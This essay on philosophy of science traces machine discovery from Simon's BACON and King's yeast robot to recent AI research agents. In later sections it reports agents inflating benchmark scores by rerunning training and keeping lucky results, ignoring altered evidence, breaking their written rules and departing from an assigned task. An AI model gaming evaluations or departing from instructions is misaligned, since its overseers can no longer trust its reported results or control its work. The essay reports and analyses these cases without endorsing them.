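Most of the rules that Popper, Lakatos and Laudan defended tell scientists how to judge an existing theory. If there are also rules for thinking of theories, a programmer can write them down for a computer to follow. Popper denied that such rules exist. From the 1970s, researchers in artificial intelligence tested his claim by building programs that looked for scientific laws.

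### Having an idea and defending it

In 1938 the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach named two questions about a scientific idea. The "context of discovery" concerns how a scientist came to think of it, and the "context of justification" concerns whether anyone has good reason to accept it. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. The dream gave no reason to believe in the ring, which chemists accepted because it explained their results, such as why replacing two of benzene's six hydrogen atoms with chlorine can produce three different compounds.

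Philosophers have drawn the line between discovery and justification in several places. Aufrecht (2010) argues that Reichenbach himself was comparing two descriptions, one of how scientists actually think and one of the tidied arguments they present in public. Popper used the distinction to limit his subject, leaving the origin of ideas to psychologists. He thought that every discovery contains an element of creative intuition that logic cannot capture.

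Feyerabend wanted to abolish the distinction between discovering a theory and justifying it. He had already told Feigl that scientists mix the two activities, and in *Against Method* he added that the standards for justifying a theory often forbid moves scientists need to make while developing it. Galileo, for example, worked out his new physics of motion while defending Copernicus, so a rule against defending Copernicus until the evidence was complete could have stopped the physics too.

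This is a good objection to making scientists finish inventing a theory before they start defending it. But how someone came up with a theory is still a separate question from why anyone should believe it, since the reasons to believe in the benzene ring do not include Kekulé's dream.

### Searching with clues

Herbert Simon, an American economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, answered Popper in "Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?" (1973). He argued that scientists find ideas by searching for them, and that some ways of searching are better than others. He took a logic of discovery to be a set of instructions for people with a particular aim, such as finding a pattern in a table of figures. Laudan later took a similar view of all rules of method.

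Simon liked to explain the value of a good search with a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who tries the 100¹⁰ combinations one by one will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. But if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and will need only about 500 attempts. A rule of thumb that uses such clues is a heuristic. "Listen for a click" makes success far more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because on another safe a dial might click in the wrong place or not at all.

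Simon also tried to keep the problem of induction out of the argument. In the string ABMCDMEFM, every third letter is M and the others run through the alphabet. Someone who notices this has found a pattern in those nine letters, even if the tenth turns out to be X. Later tests would show whether the pattern continues. Finding a pattern can have a logic only if it does not require believing that the pattern will last, so Simon's answer to Popper relies on the distinction between discovery and justification, which Feyerabend rejected.

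Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981), in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, wrote that there is no "factory method" for producing scientific truth. They called a method strong if it uses detailed knowledge of one subject, and weak if it is general enough to use on any subject. An expert in a familiar field mostly recognises what to do, but a scientist exploring a new area has only weak methods and must proceed by trial and error, as a novice does. If she knows almost nothing about the problem, these methods will be about as inefficient as searching at random.

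Feyerabend could have accepted nearly all of this, because he denied that any procedure "guarantees success" and Simon claimed only that methods improve the odds. Simon agreed that general methods are weakest in scientific revolutions, where Feyerabend found most of his cases. But Simon thought they still helped there, and he had a program to show how.

### How BACON found Kepler's third law

Patrick Langley wrote the first versions of the program in the late 1970s and named it BACON, after Francis Bacon. It looks for a quantity that stays the same from case to case, and its main heuristics are short:

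- If a quantity has the same value in every case, propose that as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other.
- If one quantity rises as another falls, multiply them.

Simon and his colleagues tried BACON.4 on the relation between a planet's distance from the sun, D, and the time it takes to orbit, P. In 1619 Kepler published the law that connects them. The figures for four of the program's six planets are enough to follow its steps. D is in multiples of the earth's distance and P is in days.

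| Planet | D | P | D/P × 1,000 | D²/P × 1,000 | D³/P² × 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 87.96 | 4.40 | 1.70 | 7.50 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 365.26 | 2.74 | 2.74 | 7.50 |
| Mars | 1.525 | 687.58 | 2.22 | 3.38 | 7.50 |
| Saturn | 9.543 | 10,765.27 | 0.89 | 8.46 | 7.50 |

Distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so the program divides D by P. The result falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. This rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies the two to get D³/P². That has the same value for every planet, so the program outputs it as a proposed law. This is Kepler's law that the square of the period is proportional to the cube of the distance.

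The program reached the law after three calculations, without trying the endless other ways of combining two numbers, because it used each failure to choose what to try next. Testing was therefore part of discovery, which fits Feyerabend's remark that scientists mix the two, although he did not expect that three lines of instructions could be enough to do this.

With a few more heuristics, BACON.4 also found Ohm's law of electric current, the law relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and several laws of nineteenth-century chemistry. It could also introduce quantities that nobody had supplied. In one run the data were the accelerations of pairs of blocks connected by a stretched spring. When the program paired block A with block B, the ratio of their accelerations was 1.20, and when it paired A with C, the ratio was 0.80. It assigned these numbers to B and C as a new property,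 which physicists call mass. When it then paired B with C, the ratio was 0.667, which is C's number divided by B's (0.80/1.20).

Alai, in *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism*, replies that this hardly counts as a theory, because the program identifies the property only by the effect that led to its introduction. He compares it to saying that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The comparison is too harsh, because the numbers from A's pairings gave the right ratio for a pair that did not include A, while citing a sleep-inducing power adds nothing to what we know about opium. Alai is right, though, that BACON.4 had no account of what mass is or why it should resist acceleration.

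### Who chose the figures

Simon and his colleagues called a planet's distance from the sun an "observable", but an astronomer sees only a planet's direction and has to calculate its distance. Venus, for example, never appears more than about 46 degrees from the sun. If Venus circles the sun, its distance from the sun must be about sin 46°, or 0.72, of the earth's. Copernicus and Tycho accepted that Venus circles the sun, but Ptolemy did not. In his system Mercury, Venus and the sun all take an average of one year to circle the earth, at very different distances, so BACON's heuristics could not have turned his figures into a law connecting distance with period.

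An objection in the spirit of Feyerabend's account of Galileo is that astronomers had done the risky part before the program started. BACON could search for a formula but not for a new astronomy. The table could have listed the planets' colours, their brightness or their distances from the earth. Astronomers knew which two quantities to put in it only because some of them had worked for decades with an arrangement of the planets that contradicted accepted physics.

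In these figures, D³/P² equals 7.5 millionths for five of the six planets, to within one part in 100,000. Real planets do not fit so closely, since Jupiter's mass shifts its value by about 0.1 per cent, so somebody probably calculated the distances from the law that the program was supposed to find. This does not ruin the demonstration, because an earlier version, BACON.3, found the law from distances close to Tycho's by allowing for small errors.

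Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, doubts that BACON explains how Kepler found his third law. Kepler worked on Tycho's observations for seventeen years before he thought of the law on 8 March 1618. He rejected it after making a mistake in checking it, then returned to it on 15 May. If finding the law took only a few steps of arithmetic on those data, the delay is hard to understand. Heeffer thinks Kepler started with proportions from music and geometry and compared them with the observations. There is little evidence that he found this law that way, but he certainly worked that way elsewhere in the book in which he published it.

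Heeffer also suspects that Langley's team designed the heuristics to produce Kepler's law. The first version of BACON used three imaginary planets with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27. Heeffer shows that a different formula fits them just as well:

P = 11D²/60 + 17D/12 − 3/5

Heeffer calls this formula simpler, but it has three adjustable numbers and Kepler's law has one. Some formula of this type will fit any three planets with different distances perfectly, so the fit is no evidence for it. A fourth planet would distinguish the two formulas, since at a distance of 16 Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and Heeffer's formula gives 69. BACON's heuristics also found many other laws. Still, the data alone did not determine the choice of Kepler's law, which the program reached because its designers had decided it should look for constant products and ratios.

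Heeffer's best example is a table Ptolemy published in the second century, showing how light bends when it passes from air into water. For rays that arrive at 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees from the vertical, the angles in the water are 8, 15.5, 22.5 and 29 degrees. The increases are 7.5, 7 and 6.5 degrees, and they keep shrinking by exactly half a degree to the end of the table. Measurements are never that regular, so somebody had adjusted them. The adjusted figures fit a quadratic formula perfectly, and a program that looked for the best fit would choose that formula over the correct law, which involves sines. At 80 degrees the table gives 50, while the true angle is a little under 48.

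Kepler used a medieval version of this table. He noticed its regular steps, concluded that its author had tampered with the measurements to make them regular, and told his readers to trust his own calculations where they disagreed with the table. He was right about the table, though he never found the correct law. This is counterinduction on a small scale, since Kepler preferred a hypothesis to the accepted observations and so discovered their flaw. BACON.4 could ignore small errors in its data, but Simon and his colleagues wrote that it could not cope with large ones or recover from a wrong generalisation.

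Their chemical example runs the same risk. BACON.4's heuristics lead from figures for hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen to Prout's hypothesis about atomic weights. The example leaves out chlorine, which did not fit the hypothesis. Chemists could ask whether their chlorine was pure, but a program given only the weights would have no data on purity.

### A robot that found something new

Critics also complained that BACON had discovered nothing. According to Alai, one of them, the British philosopher Donald Gillies, pointed out that Simon's programs only reproduced known laws. This was true, but in 2009 Ross King and his colleagues reported new results from a robot called Adam, which studied baker's yeast.

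Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in a cell, and genes carry the instructions for making them. Biologists knew that yeast contained certain enzymes but not which genes coded for them. Adam had a description of yeast's chemistry written as logical statements. It used these to generate hypotheses about which gene coded for which enzyme, and chose experiments to distinguish between them. Its laboratory equipment grew yeast strains that lacked a suspected gene and measured their growth. Adam then revised the probability of each hypothesis and chose the next experiment.

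*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) and *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) both call Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such cycles of hypothesis and physical experiment. Adam therefore shows that a machine can discover something nobody knew by following rules.

It did so within narrow limits. King's team had decided that every hypothesis would link a gene to an enzyme. In Simon's terms, Adam had a strong method, which worked because biologists already understood genes and enzymes well. No result could have led Adam to propose that enzymes do not depend on genes. Musslick and colleagues describe a similar limit on automated experimental design in general. Such systems search a space of experiments that people have defined, but new lines of research often require a new kind of experiment. Research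 agents now handle far more varied work, and Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, writes that the scientist's role can shrink largely to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it.

### Whether machine learning vindicates induction

Gillies thought that other programs had made real discoveries. In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Method* (1996), he argued that machine learning had proved Bacon right and Popper wrong about induction. Popper had called induction a myth, because he thought scientists guess at laws and then test them. Gillies countered that computers were now deriving general rules from data by following rules of inference.

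One of his examples was GOLEM, a program that in 1991 learned to predict part of a protein's shape. A protein is a chain of smaller units, and stretches of the chain often coil into a helix. Biologists could easily read the order of the units, but finding the helices took slow and expensive laboratory work. GOLEM compared proteins of known shape and produced rules that use a unit's neighbours to predict whether it lies in a helix. One rule has seven conditions, including that the unit two places earlier is not proline.

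Gillies called rules like GOLEM's new laws of nature. Alai disagrees, because the rules are very specific, fail in about a fifth of cases and may describe correlations without causes. He adds that programs of this kind connect things that biologists can already observe and have never produced a theory about unobserved things, as Newton did with gravity. Both points are reasonable, but GOLEM still counts against Popper's claim that there is no logical method of having new ideas, because its rules were new and useful and it reached them by a method that anyone can write down.

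Popper has a better defence in *Conjectures and Refutations*, where he had considered an "induction machine" and accepted that one could learn laws in a simplified world. But he pointed out that its builders would have to decide in advance what its world contains, which things count as similar and what kind of law to look for. The machine would therefore start from their assumptions rather than from pure observation. GOLEM fits this description, since its programmers specified which properties of the units to consider. Popper's logical point also stands, because Gillies showed that induction works for producing hypotheses but not that it justifies them. Biologists still have to test each rule on new proteins.

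Pietsch (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Sun*, makes a stronger claim about large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. He argues that they do this by induction, without any assumptions about language itself. He thinks they use variational induction, which compares many cases to find out which circumstances affect a result. In the sentence "The key to the cabinet is missing", changing "key" to "keys" changes "is" to "are", but changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" makes no difference. A model that has learned from enough varied sentences will predict the verb correctly in all four versions without being told about subjects and verbs. Gouy reasoned the same way when he changed one possible cause of Brownian motion at a time.

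Language models are a better case for Gillies than GOLEM was, because their builders supply much less. Linguists did not have to write down the grammar of English first. The builders still make some decisions in advance, which is what Popper asked about. They decide how to divide text into units and what counts as a good prediction. They also give the model a mechanism for relating words that are far apart, which Pietsch himself says suits natural language because distant words often depend on each other. These assumptions are much weaker than those built into BACON's columns, and they apply to many subjects.

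### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, seems to explain why builders always have to assume something. People sometimes take it as a proof that no method is better than any other.

Three boxes in a row, for example, can each contain a 0 or a 1, which gives eight possible arrangements: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. Someone who opens the boxes from left to right to find a 1 will find it on the first try in four arrangements, on the second in two, on the third in one, and never in 000. Someone who opens them from right to left will need a different number of tries for some arrangements, but the totals are the same. They also stay the same for a plan that uses the contents of one box to decide which to open next.

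The same is true of prediction. If the first two boxes both contain a 1, the arrangement is either 110 or 111, so the rule "expect more of the same" is wrong in the first case and right in the second. Over all eight arrangements, every rule for predicting the third box from the first two is right exactly four times. The theorem extends the search result to any finite number of boxes and possible contents. Any two search methods that never open the same box twice perform equally well on average over all possible arrangements.

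The average gives all eight arrangements equal weight, so whatever a method gains on some problems it must lose on others. This resembles Feyerabend's thesis, but real problems are not an even sample of everything that could happen. Suppose that in some field the contents change at most once along the row, which rules out 010 and 101. The rule "the third box matches the second" is then right in four of the remaining six arrangements, while "the third box differs from the second" is right in only two. Similarly, BACON's heuristics did well because many physical laws are simple products and ratios.

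If all arrangements were equally common, nobody could learn anything from experience. Feyerabend's own advice would be useless too, because a community with ten rival theories would predict no better than one with a single theory. The theorem also covers problems that are merely possible, while Feyerabend's thesis is about real research, so a rule's failures in arrangements that never occur don't count as exceptions that support his thesis.

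The theorem still gives Feyerabend some support. Nobody can defend a search method without saying something about the problems it is for, which is close to his own view of method. And even if past problems had a certain structure, the next one may not. A burglar who has opened many clicking safes has good reason to listen for clicks on the next one, and to try something else if the dials turn silently. BACON had no instruction for detecting that its whole approach had stopped working, so its designers would have had to notice.

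## What AI research systems hold fixed and where they succeed

An opponent of full automation can generalise BACON's limitation with the help of Feyerabend's claim about detachable procedures:

1. An automated researcher applies a procedure that its builders specified apart from the problem it is working on.
2. No procedure of that kind guarantees success in research.
3. Therefore an automated researcher cannot do everything that science does.

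Feyerabend supplied the second premise but did not apply it to machines. The nearest published version of the whole argument is *The Death Of The Scientist*, an essay by the astrobiologist Sara Imari Walker in the magazine Noema. She cites *Against Method* to dispute the idea of a universal scientific method, and adds that methods have historically arisen after discoveries. She thinks the automation of science would seem inevitable if science were only a cycle of observation, hypothesis, test and analysis, but in a scientific revolution the existing concepts fail and scientists have to invent new ones. Einstein needed seven more years to reach general relativity after he realised that physics had to go beyond the equations of special relativity. He blamed the delay on the difficulty of giving up the idea that coordinates directly measure distances and times. Current AI, Walker writes, "operates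 only within the representational schema humans give it". She considers recognising that a schema is inadequate to be "so far, uniquely human".

### Does the argument work?

The argument as numbered above is invalid, because a procedure with no guarantee of success may still succeed. Human scientists have no guarantee either. Le Verrier used the same reasoning to find Neptune and to look for Vulcan. The opponent needs a stronger second premise, that for every fixed procedure, people can make some advance that the procedure cannot. Feyerabend's historical cases give this premise some support if the procedure is a rule such as "Drop refuted theories". They give it much less support if the procedure is "Read the problem, try whatever looks promising, and keep what scores well", because that procedure leaves the researcher free to break any rule Feyerabend discussed.

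The first premise has a similar weakness. It describes BACON well, since Langley wrote the heuristics before the program received any data, but it fits a research agent built on a language model less well, because the agent chooses its tactics after reading the problem. The agent can defend a hypothesis with an ad hoc assumption and later drop the hypothesis, while the evaluator that scores its results stays the same.

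Walker's own essay contains a reason to doubt the conclusion. She accepts the physicist David Deutsch's view that brains and computers can carry out the same computations, and uses it to argue that machines will not understand more than people can. But if Deutsch is right, a machine could also do whatever people do by computation, including inventing concepts. Walker adds that individual minds are not limited to what is computable, but she offers no evidence.

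King, whose team built the yeast robot Adam, thinks engineers can automate every component of the scientific method and now only have to integrate them. But he lists one challenge as unresolved since the 1970s: how a machine can change its own representational language and invent concepts its designers never specified. King and Walker therefore agree about what is missing but disagree about whether engineers will supply it. The answer depends on what particular systems hold fixed and whether this stops them, so no argument from the word "procedure" can settle it.

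### Where the norms sit

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked an AI system to write papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The system ran the language model Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use a computer and delegate work to other copies of itself.

The agent's standards came from several places. The model had picked up unwritten research habits in training. The researchers set the goal of a publishable NeurIPS paper. The instructions required the agent to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second copy of the model judged that it had explored enough. Another copy acted as a reviewer and saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form. The agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

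The written rules were the least binding of these. In one run the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both final papers broke the page limit. The agents drifted from their explicit rules and fell back on habits that the builders could not easily inspect or change, unlike the scientist Feyerabend's opponents imagined, who follows such rules too faithfully.

Explicit rules can still help. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that planned its own work. It moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence and then to more hypotheses, without ever stating how strongly it believed something and revising that belief. The paper reports that a protocol written into the agent made it complete the cycle and tie every change of belief to specific evidence. This fits Feyerabend's comparison of reason to a map better than it fits the slogan "anything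 goes".

Feyerabend would have had most reason to distrust automated review. In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta argues that an AI scientist has to judge its own ideas, and that it can only measure them by how well they agree with existing science, often through a simulated peer review. A new framing of a problem would probably score badly. If Djajadikerta is right, such a reviewer enforces the consistency condition, though perhaps nobody intended it to.

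Djajadikerta's example is the Victorian statistician William Farr, who found that deaths in London's 1849 cholera outbreak fell with height above the Thames, and blamed bad air in low places. A machine trained on Farr's records could have predicted which districts would suffer next, but it could not have identified a waterborne germ, because nobody had recorded one. The example shows the limits of a machine that can use only the variables it is given. But the London doctor John Snow identified water as the cause without seeing the germ, partly by finding out which company supplied the houses where people had died. An agent that can request new variables could do the same, provided it identifies which ones it needs.

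Builders of AI research systems also make assumptions about what science is. In *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), an astronomer and two philosophers, criticize the many machine-learning papers that celebrate programs for "rediscovering" Newton's laws. They think these papers treat astronomy as eighteenth-century natural philosophy, which aimed to derive fundamental equations, and they are not surprised that such work has had little effect on astronomy. Modern astronomers mostly advance by building instruments that detect what existing theory does not predict. They also reconstruct the histories of particular objects and try to understand how galaxies develop from forces that physicists already know well.

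Ting and colleagues think AI is good at what Herbert Simon, one of BACON's authors, called well-structured problems, which have a clear goal and an agreed test of success. They think it is still weak at ill-structured ones, where the researcher must first work out what the problem is. Their complaint is consistent with Feyerabend's claim that the sciences have no common structure, but it is mainly an objection to the demonstrations the builders chose. Ting and colleagues also say that machine learning has already found patterns astronomers had missed in old archives, work that needs no theory of what all science has in common.

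### Two good rules and a missed discovery

A recent experiment comes close to a laboratory test of Feyerabend's thesis. In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, Cang (2026) asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, to find an unknown equation by choosing measurements. As one input rose from 0 to 10, the output declined smoothly except for a narrow peak. The peak covered 7 per cent of the range, and the four starting measurements always missed it. In each of 12 rounds, a model proposed up to three equations and chose two new points to measure.

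Cang's program ranked the equations by a standard formula that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity:

score = misfit + k ln N

A lower score is better. The misfit is the sum of the squared errors, with each error measured in units of the noise, k is the number of adjustable quantities in the equation, and N is the number of measurements. Adding a peak to a smooth curve requires three more quantities, its height, position and width, which add about 11 to the score when there are 40 measurements. If nobody has measured inside the peak, including it does not improve the fit, so the smooth curve has the lower score. If one measurement lies ten noise units off the smooth curve, that error alone adds about 100 to the smooth curve's score, so the equation with the peak scores much better.

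The models also tended to measure where their leading equations disagreed. This is normally a sensible way to choose between theories, but here the leading equations were all smooth curves that agreed across the gap containing the peak. Picking 24 points at random gives an 82 per cent chance of hitting the peak (1 − 0.93²⁴). Sonnet hit it in 19 of 32 trials and found the full equation in 7. GPT-6.1-Sol followed the disagreements more closely, hit the peak once and never found the equation. It spent most of its measurements trying to separate curves that differed by less than the noise.

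Each rule is reasonable, but together they did worse than chance. Nobody had told the models to test where theories disagree, so that preference presumably came from training. The result also complicates Feyerabend's advice about rival theories. The models had several rival theories at once, but these all made the same prediction about the hidden fact, so they could not expose it.

Another simple rule solved the problem by always measuring in the middle of the widest unexplored interval. It hit the peak in all 32 trials, although Cang had built into it which of the three inputs mattered. Feyerabend would expect this rule to fail somewhere too, and it would need a great many measurements with a hundred inputs. But a builder can combine it with the other rules, exploring widely at first and then following up surprises, as Cang recommends. The models were capable of the second stage. In a larger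 set of 64 trials, Sonnet found the equation every time it had measured at least three positions across the peak.

### Overturning a belief by proof

AI has overturned beliefs that experts held for good reasons, in a field where the standard of judgement stayed the same. One of these beliefs concerned a problem called 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. After decades of work brought only marginal gains, computer scientists adopted the hypothesis that nobody could lower the exponent. They adopted a similar hypothesis for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, where the exponent is 3. They then showed that a faster method for any of many other problems would give a faster method for one of these two, and took this as evidence that the other problems were hard as well.

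Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both hypotheses. The hypotheses ruled out any reduction in the exponents, which fall from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. The practical gain is negligible. Even with no overhead, the new 3SUM method would need a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers to halve the work.

An Anthropic employee asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depends on a related problem being hard. The model instead found the algorithm, a faster way to solve the problem, in a session that produced 16 million tokens (pieces of words) without human input.

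Its algorithm deals with a problem about triangles in networks. Researchers had considered this problem one of the most reliably hard in the field because they had converted 3SUM and the shortest-route problem into it. These conversions also mean that a fast solution to the triangle problem gives fast solutions to the other two. The model adapted an old method for multiplying large tables of numbers to skip the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried a similar approach with different algebra and failed. They then simplified and extended the model's algorithm, and an Anthropic model later verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

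The model contradicted well-supported hypotheses and abandoned its assigned task under a fixed evaluator, and Feyerabend could have cited either move with approval. A proof checker, unlike a simulated peer reviewer, does not reward agreement with experts, so a system built around one fixed standard can still do more than confirm accepted ideas. Feyerabend took most of his cases from the natural sciences, where researchers have no such checker and have to argue about what an observation means.

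Proof also leaves some decisions open. Alman and Vassilevska Williams ask which hypotheses should replace the two they refuted. One candidate is a more balanced version of the triangle problem, which the new algorithm does not speed up. A checker can verify what follows from that hypothesis, but researchers have to decide whether to trust it until it is proved or refuted.

A clear test of success is not enough to produce discoveries either. *Q* (2026), a note charting public records of discoveries in several fields, reports that people and machines are now finding software flaws far faster than before, and mathematical results somewhat faster. It finds no dramatic acceleration in optimisation, where researchers try to improve a numerical score and anyone can see whether they have.

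### Research without a proof checker

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI that lies between mathematics and open-ended research. Epoch asked two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their techniques with one from a human paper that the models had never seen. In that technique, a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

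Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but it slowed training. After adjusting for the extra time and excluding improvements from outside the task, Epoch put the figure at 15 per cent. Fable's technique brought no improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If the score of a useless technique varies by about one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will on average score one and a half points too high. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The evaluator was as fixed as a proof checker, but luck could raise the score, so the models could gain by pursuing a higher score instead of a better technique.

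Newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but it had probably seen the human paper in training and rebuilt part of the published method. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it and gave up after several disappointing experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues removed the numerical target as well. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personalities that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing credit. The papers' authors graded the results a 2 and a 1 on the conference's scale, which runs from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

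The agents handled the engineering almost without help, running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken machines. Their first hypotheses resembled those the human authors had started with, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them within hours. This was exemplary behaviour by the standard of what Lakatos called naive falsificationism, but human researchers would more often have asked whether the test was any good. The reviewer Viet Nguyen called it "a huge leap" when one agent concluded from a few failed attempts that no method of the kind it was looking for could work.

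The agents settled on a weak idea and held on to it too firmly. Over fifteen rounds of review, the reviewing copy of the model never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of the money for the model unspent. In this case the automated reviewer did not reward conformity, and the agents failed because they could not turn its criticism into a better idea. Kirgis and colleagues caution that the reviewer was given only bad papers, so nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good one.

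*The Denario project* (2025), which describes another AI research system and discusses Feyerabend, raises the hope that language models could "reassert the chaotic, cultural, and creative dimensions of science". The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did not behave much like this. They were orderly and cautious, and reported their negative results honestly.

The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the work and had their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. To check whether their own software was at fault, the team repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's program. That agent used a better dataset, but it used up its budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

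These models are no longer the best. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were progressing fast on tasks that matter for AI research, and that this progress was becoming harder to measure. The same month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees. The gap between checkable and open-ended work has therefore lasted through at least one generation of models, but progress is too fast for the gap to be a good basis for claims about what machines will never do.

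Evaluators of scientific work can also miss whether an agent used its evidence. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers altered the data so that they supported a different answer. The agents often gave the original answer anyway, and still received credit for it under both the benchmark scoring and the language models acting as judges. Claude agents averaged 95 per cent on ordinary accuracy but only 41 per cent when an answer had to follow the evidence. They responded better to the altered data when the researchers hid the names of the genes, which suggests that they had been relying on what they already knew about those genes instead of the data.

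Like an agent that ignores reversed data, Kepler trusted his own reasoning over a table of measurements, and he was right that the table was wrong. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) marks an agent as having a "commitment" when it holds an answer without full evidence and refuses to revise it. Galileo would have earned the same mark. But Kepler could explain what was wrong with the table, and Galileo used his commitment to develop a new account of motion. An agent that ignores reversed data without mentioning the conflict has not begun to do either, and a score based only on the final answer would not show the difference.

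### Can a system change its own standard?

Feyerabend cared most about research that changes the standards by which scientists judge it. Some AI systems come close to this. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Kirgis and colleagues survey, rewrites its own code, but it keeps new versions according to their scores on fixed programming tests. SAGA, another system, goes further and rewrites the scoring criteria.

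Du, Yu and colleagues (2025) built SAGA, described in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, because programs that optimise a fixed score tend to exploit its flaws. In their antibiotic project, the initial score rewarded molecules that a model predicted would kill the bacterium *E. coli* without harming people. An optimiser that used only this score produced molecules that were predicted to kill the bacteria but made poor drugs. In SAGA, one agent examines the results of each round and another proposes new objectives. In its fully automatic mode, SAGA found a trade-off between predicted killing power and suitability as a drug. It also found that its best molecules contained too many parts that the body breaks down quickly, so it created a new score for stability and searched again.

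Du and colleagues made and tested 28 of the resulting molecules. Four strongly inhibited *E. coli* when combined with a substance that weakens the bacterium's outer membrane. Only one of the four did so at a dose that caused little harm to human cells, and it still needs to be more potent. In a second project, SAGA designed small antibody fragments to attach to a protein involved in cancer, and 3 of the 24 that the team tested did attach. The score SAGA constructed separated these three from the others better than any single standard measure did, though three successes are weak evidence for a scoring method.

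SAGA does change its norms during research, which BACON could not do. In Laudan's terms, it revises its rules in light of an aim. The scientists supplied that aim, chose the separate measures for comparing the results, and ran the laboratory tests. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (2026) describes a system with the same division of labour. One of its agents writes new objective functions, but each must estimate a research goal that the agent cannot change.

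A deeper change would alter what counts as success in the laboratory. Suppose SAGA proposed a drug that leaves bacteria alive but stops them from making the toxin that causes the illness. The drug would fail a test of bacterial growth. To succeed, SAGA would have to persuade the scientists that they were running the wrong test, and nothing in its design equips it to do that.

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, want to turn aims such as understanding, surprise and novelty into objectives that a machine can compute. This would give machines more goals. But a formula for surprise is another standard fixed in advance, and Feyerabend would expect it to rule out something valuable sooner or later. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2026) raises the prior question of whether machines can and should set the goals of inquiry at all.

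Builders have a good reason to prevent a system from changing its final test, because it could then count any failure as a success. Fable's search for lucky training runs suggests that some models might do this. Human scientists don't decide alone whether the standards they propose are adopted, either. Galileo could argue for a new way of judging claims about motion, but it became a standard only because other people took it up over several generations. A machine could likewise argue for a different test and leave others to decide whether to adopt it.

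## Whether AI tools narrow or widen the range of theories

An AI system can help every scientist who consults it and still harm their field if it steers them all towards the same ideas. Suppose that 100 laboratories study a disease, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of working on an unpopular theory of its cause. The chance that at least one of them does so is 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If all 100 instead follow one research plan from a single model, which has a 1 per cent chance of recommending the unpopular theory, the chance that anyone works on it falls to 1 per cent. The average number of laboratories working on the theory is one in both cases, and looking at a single laboratory would not reveal the difference.

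### Topics, methods and theories

Scientists can differ in their topics, methods and theories. Among doctors who study peptic ulcers, one may work on diet and another on surgery, which are different topics. One may examine biopsies while another compares the records of thousands of patients, which are different methods. But if they all believe that stomach acid causes ulcers, the field has only one theory until someone proposes that bacteria cause them.

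Feyerabend's argument for pluralism needs variety of this last kind, because it concerns faults in an accepted theory that scientists can find only by using a theory that contradicts it. Ten more studies of diet and ulcers would not have helped if they had all assumed that acid causes ulcers.

Topics and methods still matter indirectly. A field that relied on Eddy Palmer's stain, which showed the relevant species poorly, would have had trouble testing the bacterial theory. But a fall in the variety of topics or methods is at most a warning that rival theories may be disappearing, and a rise does not show that anyone has proposed a rival theory.

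### Monocultures in the published record

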